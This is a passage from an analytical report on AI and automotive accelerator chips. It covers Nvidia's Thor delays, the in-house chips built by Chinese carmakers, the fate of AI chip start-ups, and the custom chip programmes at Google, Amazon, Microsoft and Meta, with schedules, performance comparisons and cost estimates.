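Estimates of Thor's delay depend on which original date they use. In late 2024, KrASIA's *Nvidia’s Thor chip setbacks test automaker confidence, opening doors for rivals*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that mass production had slipped from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and that only the entry-level version would be ready by then. A later report from the same outlets, *From dominance to doubt*, gives the original date as the end of 2024 and counts at least three postponements. Both reports rely heavily on unnamed sources. According to EVMagz's *Nvidia Faces Challenges as Thor Chip Delays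 Impact Chinese EV Makers*, the public target was early 2025, when the carmaker Zeekr was due to start production with Thor.

The first car with Nvidia's Thor chip went on sale in spring 2025, only a few months after Nvidia's public date but up to a year after the dates carmakers had reportedly worked with. Public dates therefore understate the delay when a vendor revises its plans privately with customers.

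Thor was also slower than promised. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto planned to use a version advertised at 700 TOPS. KrASIA reports that its actual performance was around 500 TOPS, which made it much harder to run Li Auto's planned four-billion-weight driving model. An engineer complained that the chip's thermal control also fell short of automotive requirements.

Several of Thor's problems came from its close relationship to Nvidia's data-centre chips. It uses the Blackwell architecture and a 4-nanometre TSMC process meant for consumer electronics, and TSMC's car-grade version of that process was not due until 2025. Nvidia could have chosen an older process, as Tesla did for its first chip, but Thor would have been slower or larger. Carmakers also had little influence over Nvidia's priorities. In the quarter ending in October 2025, car products brought in $592 million of Nvidia's $57.0 billion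 revenue, or about 1%.

Li Auto postponed the launch of its updated L series from March to May 2025 because Thor was late. KrASIA estimates that the company lost more than 10,000 sales and 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in revenue as a result. These two figures are hard to reconcile, since 10,000 cars would have had to sell for 600,000 yuan each, and even the most expensive L9 of 2026 costs 509,800 yuan. Some buyers presumably also waited for the new model, so their purchases were delayed rather than lost.

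XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, launched its P7+ in November 2024 with Orin instead of Thor. It had treated its own chip as a backup until 2023, then moved staff onto the project as Thor was delayed. DIGITIMES reports that NIO left Thor out of its 2025 models and combined its own chip with Orin and products from Horizon Robotics, a Chinese vendor.

### Chips from NIO, XPeng and Li Auto

All three carmakers now have their own chips in production cars. They took about four years to develop their first chips, compared with about 18 months for a new car, and each reportedly spent $300–400 million. Nvidia, an experienced vendor, also took four years to develop Orin, at a reported cost of billions of dollars, though it had to support many customers and sell several versions.

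| | NIO NX9031 | XPeng Turing | Li Auto M100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cars | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 | May 2026 |
| Peak TOPS per chip | About 1,000 | About 750 | 1,280 |
| Company's comparison with Nvidia | Four Orin X chips | Three Orin X chips | Target of twice Orin's performance at half the cost |
| Shipments | Over 300,000 by July 2026 | Over 200,000 by March 2026 | No total published |
| Use in 2026 | All NIO and Onvo models | Whole core range, plus Volkswagen | L9, L8 and L6 |

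Published figures for XPeng's Turing chip conflict. The Next Web's *China’s biggest carmakers are designing their own driving chips* gives 2,250 TOPS per unit, but EVMagz reports over 2,200 for the three chips in XPeng's G7 combined. Each chip would then provide about 750 TOPS, close to the 762 that three Orin X chips would provide together.

NIO and XPeng both lost Marvell as a design partner while developing their chips. XPeng began its design in 2021 and aimed for the best specifications available, but the cost became too high. It parted from Marvell, paid more than $100 million in compensation according to KrASIA, and moved to another design partner, Socionext. Marvell left the Chinese market in 2023, just as NIO was finishing its logic design, so NIO hired its own layout engineers and arranged access to TSMC directly. NIO's chip team has since grown to more than 600 people. A design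 partner can save a newcomer from hiring such a team, but it also leaves the newcomer exposed if the partnership ends.

NIO has published the most about costs. Gasgoo's *Li Bin* (2026) reports that the company spent up to $300 million a year on Nvidia chips, and that its chief executive, William Li, argues that developing a chip costs less than continuing to buy them. One NX9031, NIO's own chip, replaces the four Nvidia Orins previously in each car. NIO's vice president Ma Lin puts the saving at about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) per car (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

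At that saving, NIO would recover $300–400 million after roughly 214,000 to 286,000 cars. 郑 (2026) reported in *蔚来芯片子公司神玑首次独立参展WAIC，瞄准汽车之外AI市场* that shipments had passed 300,000 chips by July 2026. If most cars use one chip each, NIO had probably just broken even, not counting the ongoing cost of its team.

But NIO's four-Orin design dates from 2022, and Nvidia has since introduced the Orin Y, which offers about 80% of the Orin X's performance at half the price. NIO bought about 640,000 Orins in 2023. If that was also the year it spent $300 million on them, it paid about $470 per chip, or $1,880 per car, compared with about $480 for its own chip. Four Orin Ys would cost about $940, which reduces the saving to $460 per car and raises the break-even point to between 650,000 and 870,000 cars. NIO's programme still looks sound at the company's rate of growth, but much less impressive than its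 executives suggest.

Carmakers also want to avoid paying their suppliers' profit margins. Goldman Sachs put Nvidia's 2025 gross margin at 75% and Horizon Robotics' at 65%, according to The Next Web. Nvidia's figure covers the whole company, which earns nearly all its money from data centres, so its margin on car chips may be quite different. US export controls gave Chinese companies another reason to design their own chips.

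XPeng completed its move away from Nvidia in April 2026, when it put Turing into the smarter versions of its cheap Mona M03, according to Caixin Global's *XPeng Completes Shift From Nvidia to In-House AI Chips Across Lineup* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a target of nearly one million chips for the year. Volkswagen also agreed in November 2025 to use the chip in several Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *Volkswagen Turns to Xpeng Chips and Driving Tech* (2025). XPeng's engineers built in important transformer operations in 2021, but because the design is that old, the chip's basic support for large models was still incomplete by mid-2025.

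NIO is turning its chip unit, Shenji, into a vendor. It licensed the technology to another car-chip company in late 2025, according to Pandaily's *Nio's Shenji NX9031 Chip Begins First External Technology Licensing* (2025), and the unit has raised nearly 3 billion yuan. Shenji now offers versions of its chip for robots and AI agents. More customers would spread the development cost, but they would also expect software and support that NIO's own cars do not need.

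### A rare direct test against a vendor chip

Li Auto has published a comparison of the same models running on its own chip and a current rival, which most in-house programmes keep private. *M100* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares the chip with Thor-U, the version of Thor that Li Auto had used. The two chips are similar in size, have the same memory bandwidth (273 billion bytes a second), and ran within the same power budget.

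| Workload | M100 | Thor-U |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network (UniAD) | 30 frames a second | 7.9 frames a second |
| Llama 2 7B, prefill of 1,024 tokens | 79 milliseconds | 154 milliseconds |
| Llama 2 7B, decode of one token | 21.3 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |

M100 outperformed the other chip where arithmetic was the limit and matched it where memory was. With 4-bit weights, the Llama model occupies 3.5 gigabytes, which either chip would need at least about 13 milliseconds to read. NIO's chip has twice the memory bandwidth, 546 billion bytes a second by the figures in 芯智讯's *蔚来副总裁：3亿美元买英伟达芯片，不如自研省钱* (2026), so it should do better at decode.

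The driving result may exaggerate M100's advantage, because Li Auto's engineers prepared both versions and know their own chip best. By the paper's operation counts, Thor-U ran the image-processing layers at about 76 trillion operations a second, 11% of its advertised 700 TOPS, so Nvidia's engineers might have got more out of it. M100 reached about 275 trillion on the same layers, less than 40% of the peak of the units in use. Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) claims utilisation above 80%. Still, a carmaker has to choose a chip by the speeds its own engineers can obtain, and by that standard Li Auto had a good reason to switch.

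Critics accused Li Auto of burning money on the chip to follow a fashion. ChinaEVHome's *Li Auto CEO Says In-House Chips Face 'Money-Burning' Criticism* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Li Xiang, denied this. The chip cost $300–400 million over four years, or about 540–710 million yuan a year. That is a small part of Li Auto's research and development spending, which was 5.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 alone. The company lost 4.0 billion yuan in those six months, but the bigger problem was its cars, whose gross margin fell from 19.6% to 7.8%. Li Auto has also begun to use the chip outside cars. *ME-VLM* (2026) describes a robot model with four billion weights that runs on M100. Storing the weights in 4 bits reduces its performance on robot tasks by less than 1%.

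Nvidia lost important customers to these programmes, but its automotive revenue in the October 2025 quarter was 32% higher than a year earlier. Most carmakers sell too few cars with advanced driver assistance to recover the $300 million cost of developing their own chip, so Nvidia's Thor remains an obvious choice for them.

### Nvidia's yearly data-centre releases

Nvidia introduced its Hopper data-centre GPUs in 2022, Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026, with Rubin Ultra to follow in 2027. It has moved from a new product every two years to one every year, but the architecture still changes only about every two years. The Ultra versions reuse most of the previous design and add memory or faster arithmetic.

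Because each chip takes much longer than a year to develop, Nvidia has to overlap its projects. Engineers who finish the layout of one chip, for example, can move on to the layout of the next.

Nvidia can pay for all this because of its sales. It spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2025, about 10% of its revenue. That would cover about 26 chips at the $500 million each that Jayaprakash's sources estimated, although it also pays for software, networking, games and car products. An in-house programme would have to install $5 billion worth of each design to keep development at 10% of the value of its chips.

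### Blackwell's flaw and Rubin's ramp

Experienced vendors also make design errors, as Nvidia did with its Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU joins two large dies, and TSMC's engineers found a flaw in the connections between them before mass production. The flawed design could produce working chips, but too few per wafer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault", according to KrASIA.

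Nvidia's Blackwell chip was delayed by roughly half a year. Nvidia had planned to ship it in the second quarter of 2024, but the first large deliveries came in the quarter that ended in January 2025, when Blackwell brought in about $11 billion. Nvidia had to change a mask to raise the yield, without changing the chip's functions. Reports of overheating and of low yields in TSMC's new packaging process suggest that the mask was not the only cause of the delay.

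The Blackwell delay hardly hurt Nvidia. In the quarter from August to October 2024, while the chip was still held up, Nvidia took in $35.1 billion, nearly 90% of it from data centres. Customers who could not get Blackwell kept buying Hopper. A company whose only in-house chip is delayed has no older one to install in the meantime and has to buy from a vendor.

Rubin went much more smoothly. It taped out in October 2025, and Shan and colleagues date its first shipments to August 2026, about ten months later. The illustrative calendar for a chip without a respin allows 12 to 16 months. Nvidia must have committed money to production very early. The October date also refers to the complete package of processor and memory, so the processor itself may have taped out sooner.

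In August, Nvidia forecast $20 billion of sales from Rubin systems in their first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and it met the forecast. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reports that systems were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by mid-November. On 1 December, Nvidia's Ian Buck said that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). With 72 GPUs per rack and eight memory stacks per GPU, 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks of HBM4, more than a newcomer could buy at short notice.

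Supply still limits Nvidia. The bank Nomura cut its estimate of 2026 Rubin deliveries by 19%, to 1.63 million units, partly because of production constraints (EconoTimes, *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*, 2026). That estimate is hard to reconcile with Buck's figure of "more than 1,000" racks a month. A thousand racks contain 72,000 GPUs, so delivering 1.63 million at that rate would take nearly two years. Nomura may count units differently, or the actual rate may be far above 1,000 racks a month.

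Kyber, the rack design Nvidia planned for 2027, is rumoured to have slipped to 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang declared the roadmap intact in July without addressing the rumours. Racks can delay a vendor's chips, as they delayed Meta's A100s.

The size of each improvement matters as much to a rival chip designer as its date. Nvidia says Rubin systems produce ten times as many tokens per unit of energy as the first Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues put the gain at 5.4 times, comparing results from a similar stage of software development. Even that is far above the doubling every two years assumed in the earlier cost calculations. These gains are in work per megawatt, not per dollar, so they cannot simply replace that assumption, but they make a year's delay much more expensive for a company short of power. A good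 in-house chip can keep up, since OpenAI's Jalapeño beat Rubin's early results on this measure.

### Specialists without Nvidia's scale

Five start-ups founded between 2014 and 2016 tried to compete with Nvidia in data centres. All five produced working chips, and four spent years selling the chips or computing time on them.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | 2014 | About $25 million | Intel bought it in 2016, reportedly for about $400 million, and ended its main chip in early 2020 |
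| Habana | 2016 | About $120 million | Intel bought it in 2019 for about $2 billion; its Gaudi chips missed their 2024 sales target |
| Graphcore | 2016 | About $700 million | SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million |
| Groq | 2016 | At least $1.7 billion | Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion |
| Cerebras | 2015 | About $2.8 billion by February 2026 | Independent in February 2026, at a valuation of about $23 billion |

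**Nervana** had the clearest delay. Intel said in October 2017 that it would ship the first Nervana chip by the end of that year, but only development partners received it. The commercial training chip appeared in November 2019, about two years late. A month later Intel bought Habana, which already had a competing product, and soon afterwards stopped work on Nervana's training chip. Despite its decades of experience in processor design, Intel did no better than a struggling in-house programme.

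**Habana** released Gaudi in 2019, Gaudi 2 in 2022 and Gaudi 3 in 2024, but customers did not buy enough to justify continuing. Intel hoped to sell $500 million worth of Gaudi chips in 2024 and fell short. Its chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, blamed the change from one generation to the next and software that was not easy enough to use. In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores, the planned successor.

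Investors valued **Graphcore**, a British company, at $2.8 billion in 2020. Its chips relied on large amounts of SRAM, about 900 megabytes each in the second generation, so a 100-gigabyte language model would have needed more than 110 of them to fit entirely on chip. In 2022 its revenue was $2.7 million, far below its development costs, and it lost about $205 million. The company was eventually sold, reportedly for less than it had raised.

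**Groq** had the same shortage of memory capacity, but its chips generated responses for individual users unusually fast. It sold its first design, made on an old 14-nanometre process, for more than five years and turned increasingly to renting out computing time. Customers who rented did not need to know how the chip worked, because Groq's engineers got the models running on it. Groq's investors profited greatly from the Nvidia deal, but the deal left Nvidia with one fewer challenger.

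**Cerebras** makes each chip from almost an entire wafer and released new generations in 2021 and 2024. It depended for years on one customer, the Emirati company G42, which provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. It found a second large customer in January 2026, ten years after it started, when OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity worth more than $10 billion.

### Specialisation or scale?

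Specialisation may explain part of the vendors' success, but it is not enough on its own. A company that only designs chips gains experience with every project, keeps its engineers busy and is taken seriously by foundries. Nvidia's rapid Rubin ramp fits this explanation. But Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras specialised even more narrowly than Nvidia, and Habana's engineers worked on little besides Gaudi. Graphcore still ended up with only $2.7 million in revenue.

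Sales volume and software are a much better explanation for the failures. Nvidia can spread the cost of designing a chip over millions of units, and buyers already have programs that run on its chips. Graphcore had to persuade each customer to rewrite working code for a chip with an uncertain future, and without customers it could not afford to improve its software. Habana had the same difficulty, even though it was owned by Intel and had plenty of money behind it. Intel's large sales of ordinary processors did not help, because those customers ran their AI programs on Nvidia's chips.

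Nvidia's early booking of supply, its other great advantage, explains less about how these companies fared. Nervana closed before the shortage of advanced packaging and HBM began, and Graphcore had too few orders to use extra capacity. Groq's and Cerebras's original designs did not need HBM. Supply reservations matter more to a company with a competitive chip and many waiting buyers, so they matter more to OpenAI than they did to Graphcore.

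Cars are the main exception to the advantage of scale. Nvidia had more money and engineers than any carmaker, yet its chip for cars was late and used a manufacturing process designed for other products. Nvidia's size helped little because carmakers' orders were only about 1% of its sales. Mobileye was much smaller but depended on carmakers, and it had shipped 100 million chips by the end of 2021.

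An in-house programme lacks Nvidia's volume, but it starts with a customer, whereas Graphcore never found enough of them. It can also limit its software to supporting the company's own models. NIO and XPeng needed only a few hundred thousand cars to make designing their own chip worthwhile, because each car had previously contained several expensive chips. A data-centre chip that has to be replaced every year or two needs a much larger customer.

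## Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all buy enough chips to justify designing their own. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. Even Google's purchases were about four times the 41,700 chips needed to break even in the earlier example. Their own chips have had mixed results. Google's first chip succeeded, while Amazon's sold poorly for years. Meta gave up on its first chip, then built a useful second one. Microsoft did not have a competitive inference chip in service until January 2026.

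### Google's first TPU

Google had discussed custom chips since 2006 but saw little point in them, because its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few suitable programs almost for free. But in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech would require twice as many data centres. So it started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought GPUs for training.

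Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. It was deployed in data centres in 2015, apparently early in the year, so the 15 months probably began around the end of 2013. That period may not include the project's first attempt, which used FPGAs and which the team dropped after finding them slower than GPUs. Tesla took 37 months to go from forming a new team to putting chips in customers' cars.

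The team saved time by keeping the chip simple. The TPU plugs into an existing server, as a graphics card does, and the server sends it instructions, so the engineers did not have to design circuits for fetching them. The chip has only about a dozen instructions, and control logic takes up 2% of its area. The engineers also left out many energy-saving features and the circuits for skipping zero weights. As a result, a TPU running at 10% load on one network still drew 88% of its full-load power.

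The biggest sacrifice was memory speed. The chip's 65,536 multipliers could perform 92 trillion operations a second, but its ordinary DDR3 memory delivered only 34 billion bytes a second. To reach its peak speed, the chip had to perform about 2,700 operations for each byte it read. (The paper gives 1,350 because it counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation.) One heavily used network processed 200 requests at a time, so each one-byte weight was used in only 400 operations. Memory speed therefore limited the chip to 13.6 trillion operations a second on this network, and Google measured 12.3 trillion, or 13% of the peak.

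Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres, including ones for search ranking, translation and the game of Go. They compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and with one of the two dies on Nvidia's K80 card, both of which Google was using in 2015.

| Network | K80 die relative to Haswell | TPU relative to Haswell | TPU relative to K80 die |
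|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron 1 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron 2 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| Recurrent network 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent network 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional network 1 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional network 2 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

Much of the gap came from limits on response time. The developers of the first network wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 could process only 16 requests at a time, which held it to about 13,500 requests a second, or 37% of its maximum. The TPU met the limit while processing 200 at a time and answered 225,000 requests a second. But the gains varied widely between networks, and the second recurrent network ran no faster on the TPU than on the K80.

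Enlarging the multiplier array from 256 by 256 to 512 by 512 would have slowed that network down. The smaller array processes the network's 600 by 600 matrices in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds in total. The larger one would need only four pieces, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Google calculated that the faster type of memory used in the K80 would have made the TPU 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast on average, including the time spent communicating with the server, but designing the connection to that memory would have taken more than 15 months.

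Google did not publish prices, so it used work per watt as a stand-in for cost. Including the host servers' power, TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as K80 servers and 17 to 34 times as much as Haswell servers. Excluding the hosts' power, they did 25 to 29 times as much as K80 servers and 41 to 83 times as much as Haswell servers.

The comparison with Haswell overstates the TPU's advantage, because the Intel processor was running floating-point networks while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Converting one network to 8 bits made it about 3.5 times as fast on Haswell. A similar gain on every network would reduce the TPU's advantage from 41–83 times to 12–24. Nvidia soon improved its inference hardware too, releasing the P40 in 2016, which can perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second at a rated 250 watts. The TPU, rated at 75 watts, still had about 6.5 times the P40's peak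 rate per watt. Google's first chip therefore easily passes the third test, the comparison with vendor chips on sale at the time.

For its first 18 months in service, the TPU needed all 24 megabytes of its main on-chip buffer. Google then improved how its software allocated the space, and the largest of the six networks needed only 14 megabytes.

### From internal tool to product

Google has used TPUs for training as well as inference since the second generation, in 2017. It reached the seventh generation, Ironwood, in 2025 and announced the eighth in April 2026. *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Google has gone from one TPU every two years to two in one year, and that its infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, expects the pace to increase. Part of this acceleration may come from splitting the eighth generation into a training chip and an inference chip, which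 raises the number of chips even if each takes as long to design as before.

Outsiders have been able to rent TPUs since 2018. Google now also sells the hardware for use at customers' own sites, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that Google recorded its first revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026 and expects much more in 2027. Google is also courting Nvidia-backed cloud providers, according to *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026).

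Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company allocates computing capacity first to frontier AI research, then to products such as search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that analysts have cut their estimate of 2026 TPU output from about 4 million chips to about 3 million because TSMC packaging is scarce. The analysts expect 5 to 6 million in 2027.

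At 3 million chips a year, even two designs costing $500 million each would add only about $330 to the cost of each chip. Google does not publish its development costs, but it has almost certainly recovered them. It still buys Nvidia GPUs because cloud customers ask for them, and Google Cloud already runs Nvidia's Rubin systems.

Google's recent performance claims are harder to judge than those for its first chip. In *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*, 정 (2026) quotes Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, as saying that TPUs offer 2.7 times the price-performance in training and 80% more in inference. The article does not name the comparison hardware, which may have been an earlier TPU rather than an Nvidia chip.

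### Amazon

Amazon acquired its chip team in January 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up, for a reported $350 million. Annapurna's engineers designed networking chips and then general-purpose processors, both of which were already running in Amazon's data centres when the team's first AI chip, Inferentia, entered service.

| Chip | Announced | Promised for | Available to customers |
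|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | November 2018 | 2019 | December 2019 |
| Trainium | December 2020 | 2021 | October 2022 |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | 2024 | December 2024 |
| Trainium3 | December 2024 | Late 2025 | December 2025 |

Trainium, Amazon's first training chip, was about ten months late. Amazon met its dates for the next two generations, but it announced each only about a year ahead, when much of the work was already done.

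Few cloud customers used Amazon's early chips. In 2024 Business Insider reported internal Amazon figures that showed customers had used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in the previous year, and Inferentia 2.7% as much. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote that the first Trainium and the second Inferentia had weak hardware and poorly integrated software. Amazon's customers could also rent an Nvidia GPU in the same cloud and keep their existing code. Google's engineers had a much stronger reason to adapt their programs to the TPU, because their company was short of computing capacity.

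Amazon's chip programme did better once it had one large customer, Anthropic. Amazon invested $8 billion in the company, which agreed to train its models on Trainium. In October 2025 Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic and expected it to be using more than a million by the end of the year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Trainium2 had become a multibillion-dollar business, that it had grown 150% in one quarter, and that a few very large customers accounted for most of its use.

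By August 2026 Amazon's custom-chip business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year and at least doubling annually, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). That total presumably includes general-purpose processors, so Trainium's share is smaller. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said there was a "real chance" that the company would sell Trainium to data centres it does not operate.

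These figures cast doubt on a claim by Google's Kurian, who said in September that the TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's. If that meant twice Amazon's $25 billion, TPUs would make up more than half of Google Cloud's revenue, which was about $25 billion a quarter. Kurian may have compared TPUs with Trainium alone, or counted signed contracts or Google's internal use.

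Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, credit Amazon with "impressive momentum". Two years earlier, their firm, SemiAnalysis, had written only that Amazon was on a path to eventually having competitive chips. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Amazon added Trainium3SR, a system for faster inference, in December 2026. Amazon designed its open-weight model Ergo together with this system, and Ergo can generate 2,200 tokens a second on it, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

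Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. Within a year, it raised the chip's targets from six to ten times Trainium3's computing performance and from four to five times its memory bandwidth. Because computing performance will grow twice as much as bandwidth, an operator will need batches about twice as large to keep the multipliers busy, if the number formats stay the same. Memory capacity will also double, so each request will have roughly as much room for its key-value cache as before.

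智东西 attributes much of the improvement in the targets to AI agents. Amazon had them run hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel, which cut months of circuit optimisation to less than a week and made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. But a 30% gain in one circuit cannot account for a two-thirds increase in the chip's target. Amazon may have set the earlier target cautiously, or changed the design or the number format.

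Amazon has no plans to give up Nvidia's chips. Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said in December 2026 that Amazon already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would install 2 million more over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). At the $30,000 per chip assumed in the earlier example, the additional chips would cost $60 billion.

### Microsoft

When Google was deploying its first TPU, Microsoft was installing FPGAs. These were much slower, but Microsoft could reprogram them for search, networking or neural networks, and change them as models changed. Jouppi and colleagues report that the first version of Microsoft's system had 3,926 multipliers and a 200-megahertz clock, which works out to about 1.6 trillion operations a second, compared with the TPU's 92 trillion.

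Microsoft reportedly began designing a fixed AI chip in 2019 and announced it as Maia 100 in November 2023. It has 64 gigabytes of HBM with 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Nvidia's H100, already on sale, had 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second. Because memory bandwidth limits the speed of small-batch decode, Maia 100 could reach only about 54% of the H100's speed on that task, even with perfect software.

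Sources disagree about how much Microsoft used the chip. Omdia estimated that Microsoft installed about 200,000 Maia chips in 2024. The Information reported in 2025 that Microsoft used Maia 100 mainly for internal testing and ran none of its AI services on it, because the chip's designers had planned it for image processing before the boom in language models. Microsoft is unlikely to have bought 200,000 chips for testing, so at least one account must be wrong or incomplete.

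The Information also reported in June 2025 that the next chip, later named Maia 200, was at least six months late, and that mass production had moved from 2025 to 2026. It gave several causes:

- Microsoft changed the design late in the project. OpenAI had asked for new features, which made the chip unstable in simulation.
- The project was short of engineers.
- Many engineers left, and some teams lost a fifth of their members.

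All of these problems arose before manufacture, so the cost of a respin does not explain this delay.

Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026, when the chip was already running in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa. Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of HBM with 7 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and can perform just over 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, on sale at the time, offered 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth and about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Maia 200's memory bandwidth came close to Blackwell Ultra's, although The Information's sources had expected the chip to fall well short of Blackwell.

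Microsoft said that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware then in its fleet. If so, a programme that cost $500 million would have to replace about $2.2 billion of vendor hardware to pay for itself. Microsoft could easily do that by using the chip widely. However, no one outside the company has confirmed the 30% figure, and Microsoft had already spent money on Maia 100.

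InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft committed in October 2026 to a Maia expansion that will begin in 2027, reach several gigawatts and make Maia the main inference system for Microsoft's own products. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, one gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips.

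The next chip, Maia 300, is due in 2027, according to *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026). It uses a single Ethernet network both for chips that work closely together and for connections across the data centre, so chips doing prefill can pass a conversation's key-value cache to chips doing decode without switching networks. InfoQ notes that engineers have questioned the headline tokens-per-watt figure in Microsoft's announcement. Such a figure means little without the model, the batch size and the speed each user gets.

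Microsoft has reportedly used Marvell as a design partner, and in late 2025 it was reportedly discussing future chips with Broadcom. It still buys from Nvidia, including Rubin systems for its Azure cloud.

### Meta's cancelled chip

*First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook*, a 2021 paper from the company, explains why Meta's recommendation models suited accelerators. Complex models could take too long on general-purpose processors, and recommendation models need a lot of memory and fast look-ups.

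Meta designed its own inference chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), in 2020. It could perform 102 trillion 8-bit operations a second on only 25 watts, so Meta could add it to existing servers on small cards. But Meta's own data showed mediocre performance, according to TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*. The chip did well on smaller recommendation models but worse than the alternatives on larger ones, and Meta decided not to use it widely.

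This seems to be the inference chip whose cancellation Reuters reported in 2023. According to Reuters, the chip did poorly in a small test deployment, and in 2022 Meta's executives dropped the full rollout and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. SemiAnalysis blamed delays for the end of Meta's early chip work, while TechInsights blamed performance. Both could be right if Meta's models outgrew the chip during development. Neither cites the price of a respin as a cause.

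### MTIA after the cancellation

Meta kept designing chips and introduced MTIA 2i, now also called MTIA 200, in April 2024. It said the chip had gone from first silicon to running production models in 16 regions in less than nine months. The illustrative calendar allows ten months from first silicon to the first production chips. Coburn and colleagues found that MTIA 2i cut the total cost of owning and running the hardware by 44% compared with GPUs.

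If that saving excludes development costs, a $500 million programme would break even once its chips replaced GPUs that would have cost about $1.1 billion to own and run. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. If 200,000 of them were MTIA 2i, each would have to replace about $5,700 of GPU costs over its life to recover the $500 million. That seems achievable, so MTIA 2i has probably repaid its own development costs, and perhaps those of its predecessor. Omdia's estimate that Meta installed 1.5 million of its own chips in 2024 alone looks far too high compared with Meta's reported total.

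Meta has also tried to make its chips easier to program. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers adapted Triton, a language commonly used for GPU kernels, to MTIA 2i, whose hardware works quite differently from a GPU.

The next chip, MTIA 300, trains recommendation models. Most of these models' weights are in very large tables spread over many chips, so the chips spend much of their time exchanging data. In *MTIA 300*, Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) describe how Meta put the network connections inside the chip's package and gave communication its own 16 processing engines. Communication therefore doesn't compete with the model's arithmetic for the same circuits, as it does on a GPU, and running both at once slows large matrix multiplications by less than 0.5%. ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that MTIA 300 matches GPUs at a competitive cost of ownership,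 with a speed-up of more than 1.8 times on the forward and backward passes of training.

Meta is now moving from recommendations to language models. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) sets out the plan for the chips that follow MTIA 300:

| Chip | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | Two compute dies; five times MTIA 300's 8-bit arithmetic rate; 51% more HBM bandwidth | Laboratory tests finished by March 2026 |
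| MTIA 450 | Twice MTIA 400's HBM bandwidth, to speed up decode | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | 50% more HBM bandwidth than MTIA 450, and up to 80% more capacity | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

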